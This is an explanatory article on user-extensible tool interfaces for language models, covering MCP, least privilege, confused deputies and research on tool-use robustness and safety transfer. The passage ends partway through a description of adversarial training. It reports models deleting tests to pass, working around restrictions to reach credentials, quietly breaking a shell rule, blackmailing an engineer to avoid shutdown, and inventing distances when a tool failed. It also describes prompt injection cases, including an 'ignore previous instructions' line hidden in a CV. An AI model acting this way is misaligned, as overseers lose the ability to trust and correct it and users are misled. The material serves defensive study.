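# Isolation and access control for user-extensible tool interfaces in machine learning systems

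## What is a user-extensible tool interface, and what is the alternative?

On its own, a language model can only produce text. To look up a customer's record, send an email or run a program, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model outputs a call to them. A user-extensible tool interface lets users, or companies with no tie to the model's developer, connect more tools after training. The alternative is for the developer to choose the tools before training and train the model on exactly those. Many products combine the two. The choice affects how well the model uses its tools and how much harm a badly built or malicious tool can do.

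### One tool call, step by step

The model knows a tool only through its tool definition, which consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format listing the arguments the tool accepts. A definition for a tool that reads invoices might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "description": "Extract supplier, amount and due date.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
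    "properties": {
      "document": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["document"]
  }
}
```

The host, which is the application that runs the model, puts definitions like this one into the model's context (the text the model takes in at each step), next to the user's request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the next steps. If the model chooses to use a tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host's code runs the function and adds the output to the conversation. The host then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes its answer instead of requesting another tool.

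In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the host supplies a `get_weather` definition with one required argument, the location. The model requests `get_weather` with "San Francisco, CA". The developer's code looks up the weather and returns the string "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". On the second pass, the model turns that string into a sentence for the user.

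The model doesn't run anything or see the code behind the definition, so it can't check that a function matches its description. The input format constrains the form of the arguments but doesn't guarantee that their values are appropriate. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. Some models ask which city, while others may fill in New York.

### Who writes the definition, and who runs the code

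Anthropic sorts tools into three kinds. For a user-defined tool, the developer of an application writes the definition and the application runs the code. Anthropic puts the vast majority of tool-use traffic in this group. ("User" here means the developer who builds on Anthropic's interface, not the person typing into the finished product.)

A trained-in tool also runs in the developer's application, but Anthropic publishes its definition and has trained the model on it. The five trained-in tools run shell commands, edit text files, keep notes in memory, control a desktop and control a browser. Anthropic says the model calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, but this claim needs separate evidence.

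With the remaining kind of tool, the vendor runs the code as well. Web search, web page fetching and code execution in Anthropic's environment work this way. The developer enables the tool and reads the results, and the loop of calls and outputs normally runs on Anthropic's servers.

This scheme has no separate category for user-added tools, which a user or a third party connects after training. For the model, a user-added tool is equivalent to a user-defined one, since both definitions are new to it at run time. But a developer who writes a tool for an application knows what its code does, while someone who adds a stranger's tool to an assistant usually has only the description, as does the model.

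### From a closed training loop to an open interface

A product built with a closed training loop is at the closed end of the range. The developer fixes the tools, runs the model on tasks that need them, updates the model on the results, and ships the product with the same tools and no way to add others. Every tool definition the model receives in use also appeared in training, and the developer has had the chance to observe how the model uses each one.

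Products become more open as more people can add tool definitions. An application's developer may write a few tools for one business. A host's operator may admit third-party tools from a list it controls. The most open hosts accept any tool whose address a user pastes in, and nobody except the tool's maker may well have looked at the definition before it reaches the model.

A closed set of tools can still give a model broad access to a machine. A product may have only a few fixed tools, but if one of them is a shell tool that the model was trained to use, the model can run any program that its account is allowed to run. "Closed" describes only who may add tools, so the developers of a closed product still have to decide what its tools can access.

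User-extensible tool interfaces are recent. In March 2023 OpenAI launched plugins for its chatbot ChatGPT, and twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram, supplied the first ones. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, each plugin came with a manifest file that held one description for people and another for the model, and ChatGPT showed the model documentation for the plugins the user had enabled. Developers initially had to join a waitlist to build plugins. OpenAI also hosted two plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter, so ChatGPT offered both first-party and third-party tools from the start. Function calling, another name for tool use, gave developers the same mechanism in their own applications. OpenAI had predicted in the launch post that open standards would emerge, and in November 2024 Anthropic introduced one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).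 The specification from Model Context Protocol (2024) already included a warning that the protocol opens paths to "arbitrary data access and code execution".

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth. The main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, under the schedule that Model Context Protocol announced in November 2026.

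### How the Model Context Protocol works

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code as examples. The host runs the model, holds the user's credentials and passes on tool calls. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to the host. A client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients.

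The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The host combines the definitions from all connected servers into one list for the model. When the model requests a tool, the host identifies which server provides it, and the client connected to that server sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments. The result then goes into the conversation. This is the same loop as before, but MCP standardises the communication between the host and the tool, and only that part, so one server can work with many different hosts and models.

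Some finer points in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) turn out to matter for security:

- A server's list of tools may change over time, so the definitions a user saw on the first day need not be the ones the model reads a month later.
- Tool names have to be distinct only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and it falls to the host to tell them apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of each name.
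- A definition may include annotations, which are the server's own account of how the tool behaves. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The protocol has been stateless since the July 2026 version, meaning that each request carries all the information needed to process it. If a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call.

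Servers can offer resources and prompts as well as tools, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) separates them by who controls their use. The model decides when to call a tool. The host application decides when to attach a resource, which is data such as a file's contents or a project's change history. The user picks a prompt, a template that typically appears as a menu option or a slash command. A server for a database might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with worked examples. Only the tool lets the model act, but text from all three can end up in the model's context.

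Servers are either local or remote. A local server runs on the user's own machine, and the host typically starts it there and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs on its operator's infrastructure, and hosts reach it over the web; one remote server will typically serve many clients. The two call for different kinds of trust. Local code runs next to the user's files. Remote code runs out of sight, and its operator can change it at any moment without anyone else noticing. (Remote servers also need a way to check who is calling, for which MCP has a set of authorization rules.)

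Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and gives each server only what it needs. How well this works depends on the host, because MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", as the specification's introduction acknowledges. Words such as MUST and SHOULD also have formal force in the specification only when capitalised. The sentence that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool uses a lower-case "must", so it lacks that force, and the capitalised rule about keeping a human able to refuse calls is a SHOULD rather than a MUST.

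### Least privilege, confused deputies and prompt injection

Computer security had names for much of this long before language models. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it sixth among eight design principles for protecting information on shared machines. In the wording that *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The 1975 paper gives the example of an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but only other staff can print the full passenger list. A third party's tool is a borrowed program, and the paper's glossary defines confinement as letting such a program work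 on your data while making sure that it can't release the data to anyone else.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The billing records were in the same directory, and one day a user named the billing file as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

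Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct. The compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to pass the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

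Prompt injection is text in a tool's output or other data that the model wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

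Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can fix by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets data as a command. David C argues that this remedy has no counterpart in a language model, which takes in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. On this view the model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and designers should focus on limiting what it can do once confused. This judgement about how current models work doesn't prove that no remedy exists, but it does explain why so many controls on open tool interfaces sit outside the model.

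### A freelancer's assistant

Suppose a freelance illustrator uses an AI assistant for business tasks. The same company built the host and trained the model to use four tools: `search_mail`, `send_mail`, `read_file` and `write_file`. To avoid copying figures out of suppliers' invoices by hand, the illustrator adds a fifth, the `read_invoice` tool from earlier, which a small software firm offers through a remote MCP server. The company did not train the model on this tool and does not know it exists.

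The illustrator asks the assistant to enter this month's invoices in the ledger. The model requests `search_mail` and gets back three messages with invoices attached. It then requests `read_invoice` three times, passing the contents of one invoice each time, and the firm's server returns the supplier, amount and due date. Finally, the model requests `write_file` to add three lines to the ledger.

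| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | The chat, and whatever calls and results the host displays | Give instructions, add or remove tools, refuse a call if the host asks first |
| Host | The whole conversation, every call and result, the credentials for mail and files | Run the mail and file tools, forward calls to the invoice reader, block any call |
| Model | All five definitions, the illustrator's messages, every result | Request any of the five tools with any arguments |
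| Invoice firm | The arguments of each call to its server | Return any text as a result, change the tool's code or definition later |
| Suppliers | Their own correspondence with the illustrator | Send messages and invoices whose text may reach the model |

The firm also offers a version of its server that runs locally. The invoices could then in principle stay on the illustrator's computer, but the firm's code would run there too. Unless something confines it, that code would have the same access to the disk and the network as any other program the illustrator starts.

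In the remote version, the firm receives no password and has no connection to the mailbox. It receives whatever the model writes into the `document` argument. The input format requires a string, which can hold one invoice or a month of correspondence. The text that the firm's server returns is just as loosely defined, and it goes into the same context as the illustrator's instructions and messages, where the model can also call `send_mail`.

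## How much better does a model use the tools it was trained on?

Anthropic reports in its documentation that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful task records that use exactly the published tool definitions. It expects this training to help Claude call the tools reliably and recover from errors, but the documentation includes no figures for either effect.

OpenAI gives more detail in its prompting guide for the Codex models, which are tuned for programming (the guide covers versions up to GPT-5.3-Codex). OpenAI trained these models to edit files with a tool called `apply_patch`, which has its own notation for changes, and strongly recommends using its exact implementation. OpenAI says other tools, including those provided through MCP, "can work but it requires more tuning and experimentation".

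Much of the guide is about making new tools resemble old ones. A tool that wraps a terminal command works best when its name, arguments and output stay close to those of the command. But the guide says a tool that really is new should look different. If the results of a search by meaning look like those of ripgrep, a text search program familiar to the model, the model may fall back into "old habits". The advice deserves some weight because OpenAI has watched customers build on these models, but the guide has no scores to support it either.

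### How training ties a model to particular tools

Developers train models to use tools in two main ways, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from finished examples. Each example is a trajectory, a record of one task from the user's request through every tool call and result to the final answer. At each step, training raises the probability that the model gives to the recorded action *a* after the history *h* of everything before it. Formally, training minimises

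$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\right]$$

where *D* is the set of examples and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the action.

This formula rewards only matching the record. Suppose every example that needs a map position calls `search_map_coordinates`. A model can match the record by reading the tool's description, or by learning to associate questions about positions with that string of characters. Both strategies score equally well as long as the same name is always paired with the same function, as it is in a closed training loop.

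In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own calls, software runs them, and a reward scores the outcome. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. A call to the wrong tool returns an error or a useless result and usually lowers the reward, so training somewhat encourages the model to read the tool definitions and results. But rewards can also teach assumptions. If every training task has an answer, giving some answer always gets more reward than giving up.

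### 860 calls to a tool that wasn't there

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models whose weights anyone can download. It reported that the larger one scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from software projects, each with tests that check the repair. The same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) identified a major cause from the posted logs. The model had called `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness didn't define that tool. (A harness is the software around a model: its tools, system prompt, context management and error handling.) When Mavrin added the tool, using OpenAI's own code for it, this failure disappeared.

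OpenAI had not disclosed which tools it used to train gpt-oss, so Mavrin inferred them from the model's behaviour. When given fragments of reasoning from old logs but no tool definitions, the model still tried to call tools, most often `container.exec`, which runs commands. When asked to list its file-browsing tools, it gave more than 170 names, most of them invented. Mavrin compared this list with the model's actual calls and confirmed `print_tree`, `search`, `open_file` and `apply_patch`. The model also described `write_file` and `delete_file` but never called them.

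Mavrin then defined the recovered tools in the system message. On prompts that asked the model to explore a code base, the rate of calls to `print_tree` rose from 29.4% to 98.6%. The model didn't call the tools reliably when they were defined in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation puts them.

Mavrin also restored Harmony, the message format OpenAI used in training, which keeps reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. Most other software converts Harmony to a more common format, which may distort the model's output. With both the tools and the format in place, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort, compared with a published 60.7%. At medium effort it scored 53.3%, compared with a published 53.2%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 91.7%, compared with a published 90.4%.

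The published scores were real, but they depended on a setup that OpenAI had not described. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect is due to the tools. The reproduction also covers only the smaller model, so it doesn't establish Mavrin's claim that the 36-point gap for the larger one is the expected result of a mismatched harness. The 860 calls are still good evidence of a strong habit, which would probably lead the model to call a user-added tool that happened to be named `apply_patch`.

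### What happens when the tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such habits under controlled conditions in a problem setting they call OpenAgent, which covers four kinds of shift between training and use. Users may phrase their requests differently. Tools may have new names, new meanings or a new order of use. Tool results may contain errors, blanks or corrections that were absent from training. The whole domain may also change, which changes the requests, tools and results together. Mistakes can compound, because a bad result enters the history on which every later call depends.

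Their test environment is a database of places in Beijing with twelve tools. Random strings replace the names and phone numbers, so the model can't answer from memory. The main lookups only go from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a phone number, and from a phone number to a name. The model therefore has to look up the name before it can get the coordinates for a phone number.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,050 examples. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, basing 80% of the reward on correct answers and 20% on correct format. The test had 880 questions about places that didn't appear in training. On the original tools, the model answered about 29% correctly before training, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% after GRPO.

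The table gives the final models' accuracy, in percent, after each change. A range covers the results for three tools, which the researchers changed one at a time.

| Change at test time | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 82 | 91 |
| Tool has a synonym for a name | 24–30 | 75–82 | 88–92 |
| Tool has a random identifier for a name | 22–23 | 60–68 | 79–91 |
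| Familiar name has a new meaning | 19–23 | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| Dependencies between tools run backwards | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Tool returns nothing | 18–21 | 46–62 | 50–69 |
| Error message points to another tool | 23–24 | 49–65 | 89–90 |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 14 | 75 | 61 |
| Whole domain changes to medical registration | 27 | 59 | 88 |

Ordinary renaming did little harm, but giving familiar names new meanings did much more. In the test of new meanings, `get_adult_cost_by_name` remained available but was now described as a tool that calculated service fees and must not supply ticket prices. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, supplied those prices instead. The supervised model called the old tool about five times as often as the reinforcement-learning model did.

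In another altered description, the distance tool always returned the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, a fixed value for connectivity tests. In one transcript, a trained model paraphrased this description, called the tool anyway, and gave the result as the answer to a question about two other places.

Neither training method produced a model that handled reversed dependencies well. Both models often followed the old order even though the documentation stated the new one.

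When an error message named a replacement tool, the reinforcement-learning model switched to it or found another route, and its performance barely dropped. The supervised model tended to treat the error as a success and continue with its plan. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the supervised model reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as though it had calculated it. The reinforcement-learning model reported that the tool was unavailable, but in one case it then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution.

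They also added new tools that did the work of two old ones in a single call, which is similar to a user connecting a better tool. Neither model lost much accuracy. But the supervised model mostly kept using the old tools in two steps, and the reinforcement-learning model used the new tools roughly seven to fourteen times as often as the supervised model did. A user who adds a better tool to a supervised model may benefit very little.

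Reinforcement learning was not always the more robust method. It lost 30 points when irrelevant text surrounded the request. Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training goes on, but their scores are more mixed. When random identifiers replaced names, the supervised model's accuracy rose for all three tools between step 200 and step 800. The final models, though trained on fixed tools, still scored well above the untrained one in every row of the table. The clear exception is refusal. The untrained model declined 12.2% of the tasks that a fatal error had made impossible, compared with 0.2% after supervised fine-tuning.

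### Training on deliberately altered examples

The remedy that Lv and colleagues propose is to put some disorder into the training data. Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning replaces a share of the clean examples, 30% by default, with altered versions of three types:

- A tool call meets an unexpected response, such as a notice that the tool is obsolete, and the example continues with a sensible correction.
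- A tool fails for good, and the example ends with a refusal.
- Tool names and documentation appear in different words.

They tested it only on the supervised model. Each cell in the table shows the result for plain fine-tuning, then the result for fine-tuning with altered examples. The accuracy columns give the percentage change from accuracy on the original tools. The last column gives the share of impossible tasks that the model refused.

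| Training steps | Familiar name, new meaning | Redirection to another tool | Reversed dependencies | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −67.7 → +28.6 | −48.2 → +26.5 | −39.9 → +22.7 | 0.3 → 99.3 |
| 400 | −53.9 → +5.6 | −45.4 → +4.9 | −32.5 → −2.8 | 0.0 → 97.8 |
| 600 | −51.3 → −2.5 | −46.4 → −2.9 | −33.0 → −10.7 | 0.1 → 99.6 |
| 800 | −50.4 → −4.1 | −45.3 → −5.3 | −28.0 → −9.8 | 0.2 → 99.6 |

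The gains are large, but two of the columns need caution because they don't match the paper's appendix. The plain scores under "reversed dependencies" are the ones the appendix gives for the change of domain. For reversed dependencies, the appendix gives the plain model's loss at step 800 as 52%, not 28%. For redirection, it gives a loss at that step of between 21% and 41%, depending on the tool. The results for changed meanings and for refusals don't have this problem.

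Training on each type of alteration mostly fixed the weakness it resembled. Training with unexpected responses alone nearly removed the loss on redirection but left refusals at 1.7%. Training with fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2% but left the loss from changed meanings at 38.9%. The researchers generated the alterations without using the specific test variants, but both sets cover the same broad types. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to expect renamed and broken tools, but it is less clear whether it could handle a change that nobody anticipated.

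The study used only one small model, twelve tools and simple questions about places. Lv and colleagues also replaced the distance tool with a live route service and retrained both models, and the same patterns appeared. This addresses the concern that synthetic results caused the failures, but it doesn't show whether larger models would fail in the same way.

### Larger open models in an unfamiliar harness

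*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) studies models of 30 to 32 billion parameters. Open models of this kind learn programming mostly from trajectories that researchers collected in a single harness, OpenHands. One, from the company Nebius, scored 49.7% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers only a command line. Another, SWE-Lego, fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in the OpenCode harness because OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool-call format.

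Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the gap, since the base models (the same models before this fine-tuning) varied less. The base models did vary less in percentage points, but they still varied by 14 and 21 points. Qwen3-32B dropped from 29% in OpenHands to 8% in mini-SWE-agent without this fine-tuning, a larger proportional drop than for any of the three models built on it. The fine-tuned models also beat their base models in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. Apart from broken formats, specialised training seems to have given these models a benefit that only partly carries over to other harnesses, and it rarely left them worse off.

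The harness used during training can help the benefits of that training carry over to different tools. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents trained in a text-based household game. Agents trained in a bare harness performed drastically worse when the tools changed substantially. Training in a more informative harness reduced this loss, but adding the harness after training recovered little of it.

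A tool's name can affect whether a model chooses the right tool, even if the model wasn't trained on that tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) renamed tools to fit what the model would expect from their descriptions, which raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing tools from 58.1% to 68.6%. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) corrupted lists of tools by swapping their names, so that each name sat on another tool's description. Replacing all names with neutral identifiers narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted lists for every model, in several cases by more than half. A host can easily give user-added tools neutral identifiers, but Lv and colleagues' results suggest this would be a bad idea for tools the model already knows by name.

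### Strong models in other companies' harnesses

If familiar tools gave the strongest models a large advantage, those models should do best in the harness their developer built for them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Finding the Right Fit* with 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Five models each ran in four general harnesses. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. The benchmarks covered general terminal use (TUA-Bench), professional workflows (ALE-CLI) and hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4). Scores are out of 100.

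| Benchmark | Model | Developer's own harness | Best other harness | Average of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| TUA-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| ALE-CLI | GPT-6 Astra | 56.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.6 | 60.3 | 54.0 |

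Li and colleagues conclude that a developer's own harness isn't reliably the best choice for its model. GPT-6 Astra never got its best score with Codex. Claude got its best score with Claude Code on two benchmarks, but Claude Code trailed by 8 points on the third.

That comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because it sets one harness against the best of four, and with a single counted run per task, the best score may owe something to luck. The last column uses the same scores to compare the developer's own harness with the average alternative. The developer's harness wins in five of six cases, by 5 to 8 points for Claude and by less than 2 for GPT-6 Astra. So models may do better in their developer's harness, at least in Claude's case, but a well-chosen outside harness can match or beat it.

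A difference of a few points may also be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changes. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Switching the model changed the outcome of 26%.

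On a larger set of 445 tasks and four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in either of the other harnesses, with intervals from roughly 0 to 4. A native harness could plausibly give an advantage of that size, but there could also be no advantage. Liu and Han found larger effects in particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

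In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar comparison based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own general harness, which generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

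METR lists some reasons why its test may understate how well the specialised harnesses perform. It used GPT-5 rather than the variant tuned for Codex, and its adaptations of both products were rough. Both products are also designed for use with a person in the conversation, but these tasks ran without one. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply.

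### Which part of the difference comes from the tools?

Switching harnesses changes much more than the tools, and many of the largest score gaps have other causes. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands and 30% in PI, a lean harness with four tools. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, which happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its shell calls and got its best score in PI. The 8-to-9-point deficit in Liu and Han's study appears to come from a limit on response length, since OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when the limit cuts off a response.

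Sometimes the tool definition causes the failure. Kimi K3 repeatedly called OpenHands' editing tool without the required content, and OpenHands stopped 48 of the model's runs for repeating the same failing action. The same model avoided this problem in openJiuwen, a harness with separate tools for writing and editing.

Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, and separately without its shell, keeping the rest of the harness the same. In each test, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. With so few tasks, the test could easily miss a difference of several points. The model also still had other familiar tools, so the result shows that it can do without a particular tool, but not that it would use an unfamiliar one equally well.

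This gap runs through all the evidence on strong models. Nearly every harness in these comparisons offers a command line, probably the most familiar tool of all. None of the comparisons gives a leading model a trained-in tool and then an unfamiliar equivalent, with everything else fixed, and that is the comparison Anthropic's claim is about. For strong models at programming work, an advantage of a few points fits the results, and so does none at all. The large losses come from small models with narrow training, and from formats that the surrounding software can't read. (Whether a model's trained caution carries over to new tools is a separate question, which accuracy scores can't settle.)

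This is fairly reassuring for the illustrator's `read_invoice`, which has a descriptive name, takes one argument, and doesn't duplicate a tool the model was trained on. An assistant that learned one `search` tool in training would be less likely to use a different, user-added `search` correctly.

The results a tool returns may affect task completion more than its definition does. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that seven models completed 97.9% of tasks under clean conditions and 91.8% with altered tool definitions. With corrupted or incomplete tool results, they completed 45.5%, and no model reached 60%.

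## Does safety training carry over to tools the model has never seen?

A model can call an unfamiliar tool correctly and still do harm with it. For example, an email that passes one supplier's bank details to another is a valid tool call. Developers train and test for this kind of mistake separately from whether the model calls tools correctly, and they can do so most thoroughly when they know which tools the model will have.

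### What a fixed set of tools makes possible

Before the illustrator adds `read_invoice`, the company knows that the model behind the assistant will have `search_mail`, `send_mail`, `read_file` and `write_file`, so it can build thousands of practice mailboxes around those four tools. In one, a supplier asks for another customer's address. In another, an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The company runs the model in each mailbox, records every call, rewards the model for finishing the job without leaking anything, updates it and repeats the process. If the model overwrites a ledger instead of adding to it, the company sees the call to `write_file` and can write new practice cases about ledgers.

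Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on how it tested the model, gives an idea of how much a developer can observe during training. Software built on an older Claude model summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. Claude models then read about 400 of them in full, and a person checked the notable findings. In some episodes, Opus 5 had deleted tests in order to pass or worked around a restriction to reach credentials it wasn't meant to have. A developer that finds such behaviour during training can still change the rewards.

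The company can't do any of this for `read_invoice`, because it doesn't know that the tool exists or what the firm's server will return. It has to hope that the behavior the model learned with four other tools carries over to this one.

Those habits can fail even with familiar tools. Anthropic's internal monitoring found a case in which a near-final version of Opus 5 had been told not to use shell commands if its tool for fetching web pages failed. The model considered this rule in its reasoning, justified an exception, downloaded a page with a shell command and didn't tell the user. This was rare, with attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions appearing in less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. But one tool can provide a way around a limit on another, as it did here, and each tool a user adds may create a workaround that no training example covered.

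### From chats to tool calls

Anthropic has seen safety training fail to carry over, though to a new kind of task rather than a new tool. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting. But in fictional tests where the Claude 4 models worked alone and could call tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

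Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third. They think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

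They then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model declines temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
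| The same, with better reasoning about why | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model still misbehaved at two-thirds of the original rate after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining a very similar temptation. The examples in the next row came from a model whose instructions encouraged it to reason about its values. The researchers removed those instructions before training, leaving only the better answers.

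Training on cases so close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, had a blackmail rate close to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. A developer who relied on the blackmail test would have thought Sonnet 4.5 safer than it was.

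Training on the advice chats led to better audit results than any other training set in the comparison, even though the chats contained no tool calls and the user rather than the model faced the dilemma. Chats can therefore improve how a model behaves with tools, but their quality matters a great deal. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

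In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Similar gains from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Tool definitions that the model never needs

Another experiment bears more directly on open interfaces. Kutasov and colleagues started with chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into helping. They left the user's messages unchanged but added definitions of tools that were useless for the requests, and gave the model more varied and complex instructions. When they mixed these chats into reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

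The researchers describe the effect as substantial in the post's introduction but as "small but significant" in the section on the experiment. They also changed the tool definitions and the instructions together, so the tools may account for only part of the effect. Even so, developers can easily apply the idea by showing a model many different tools during safety training, though they can't train it on every tool that users might add. Lv and colleagues' altered training examples are based on a similar idea.

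These experiments tested whether a model declines to do something wrong when it understands what its tools do. None of them gave a model the same temptation with both a familiar tool and a new one. A model may not understand what a user-added tool does. If a tool called `tidy_mailbox` claims to archive old messages but its code deletes them, even a model with excellent values will delete the illustrator's mail.

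### Training against an automated attacker

Prompt injection is harder to train against than temptation, because attackers search for the inputs that training missed. In adversarial training, the developer runs the same kind of search. An automated attacker looks for injections that work, the developer trains the model to resist them, and the attacker then attacks the improved model.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this works for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf:

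1. The attacker, itself a language model, writes a possible injection, such as an email with hidden instructions.
2. A simulator works out what the browser agent would do if it came across the email. It returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
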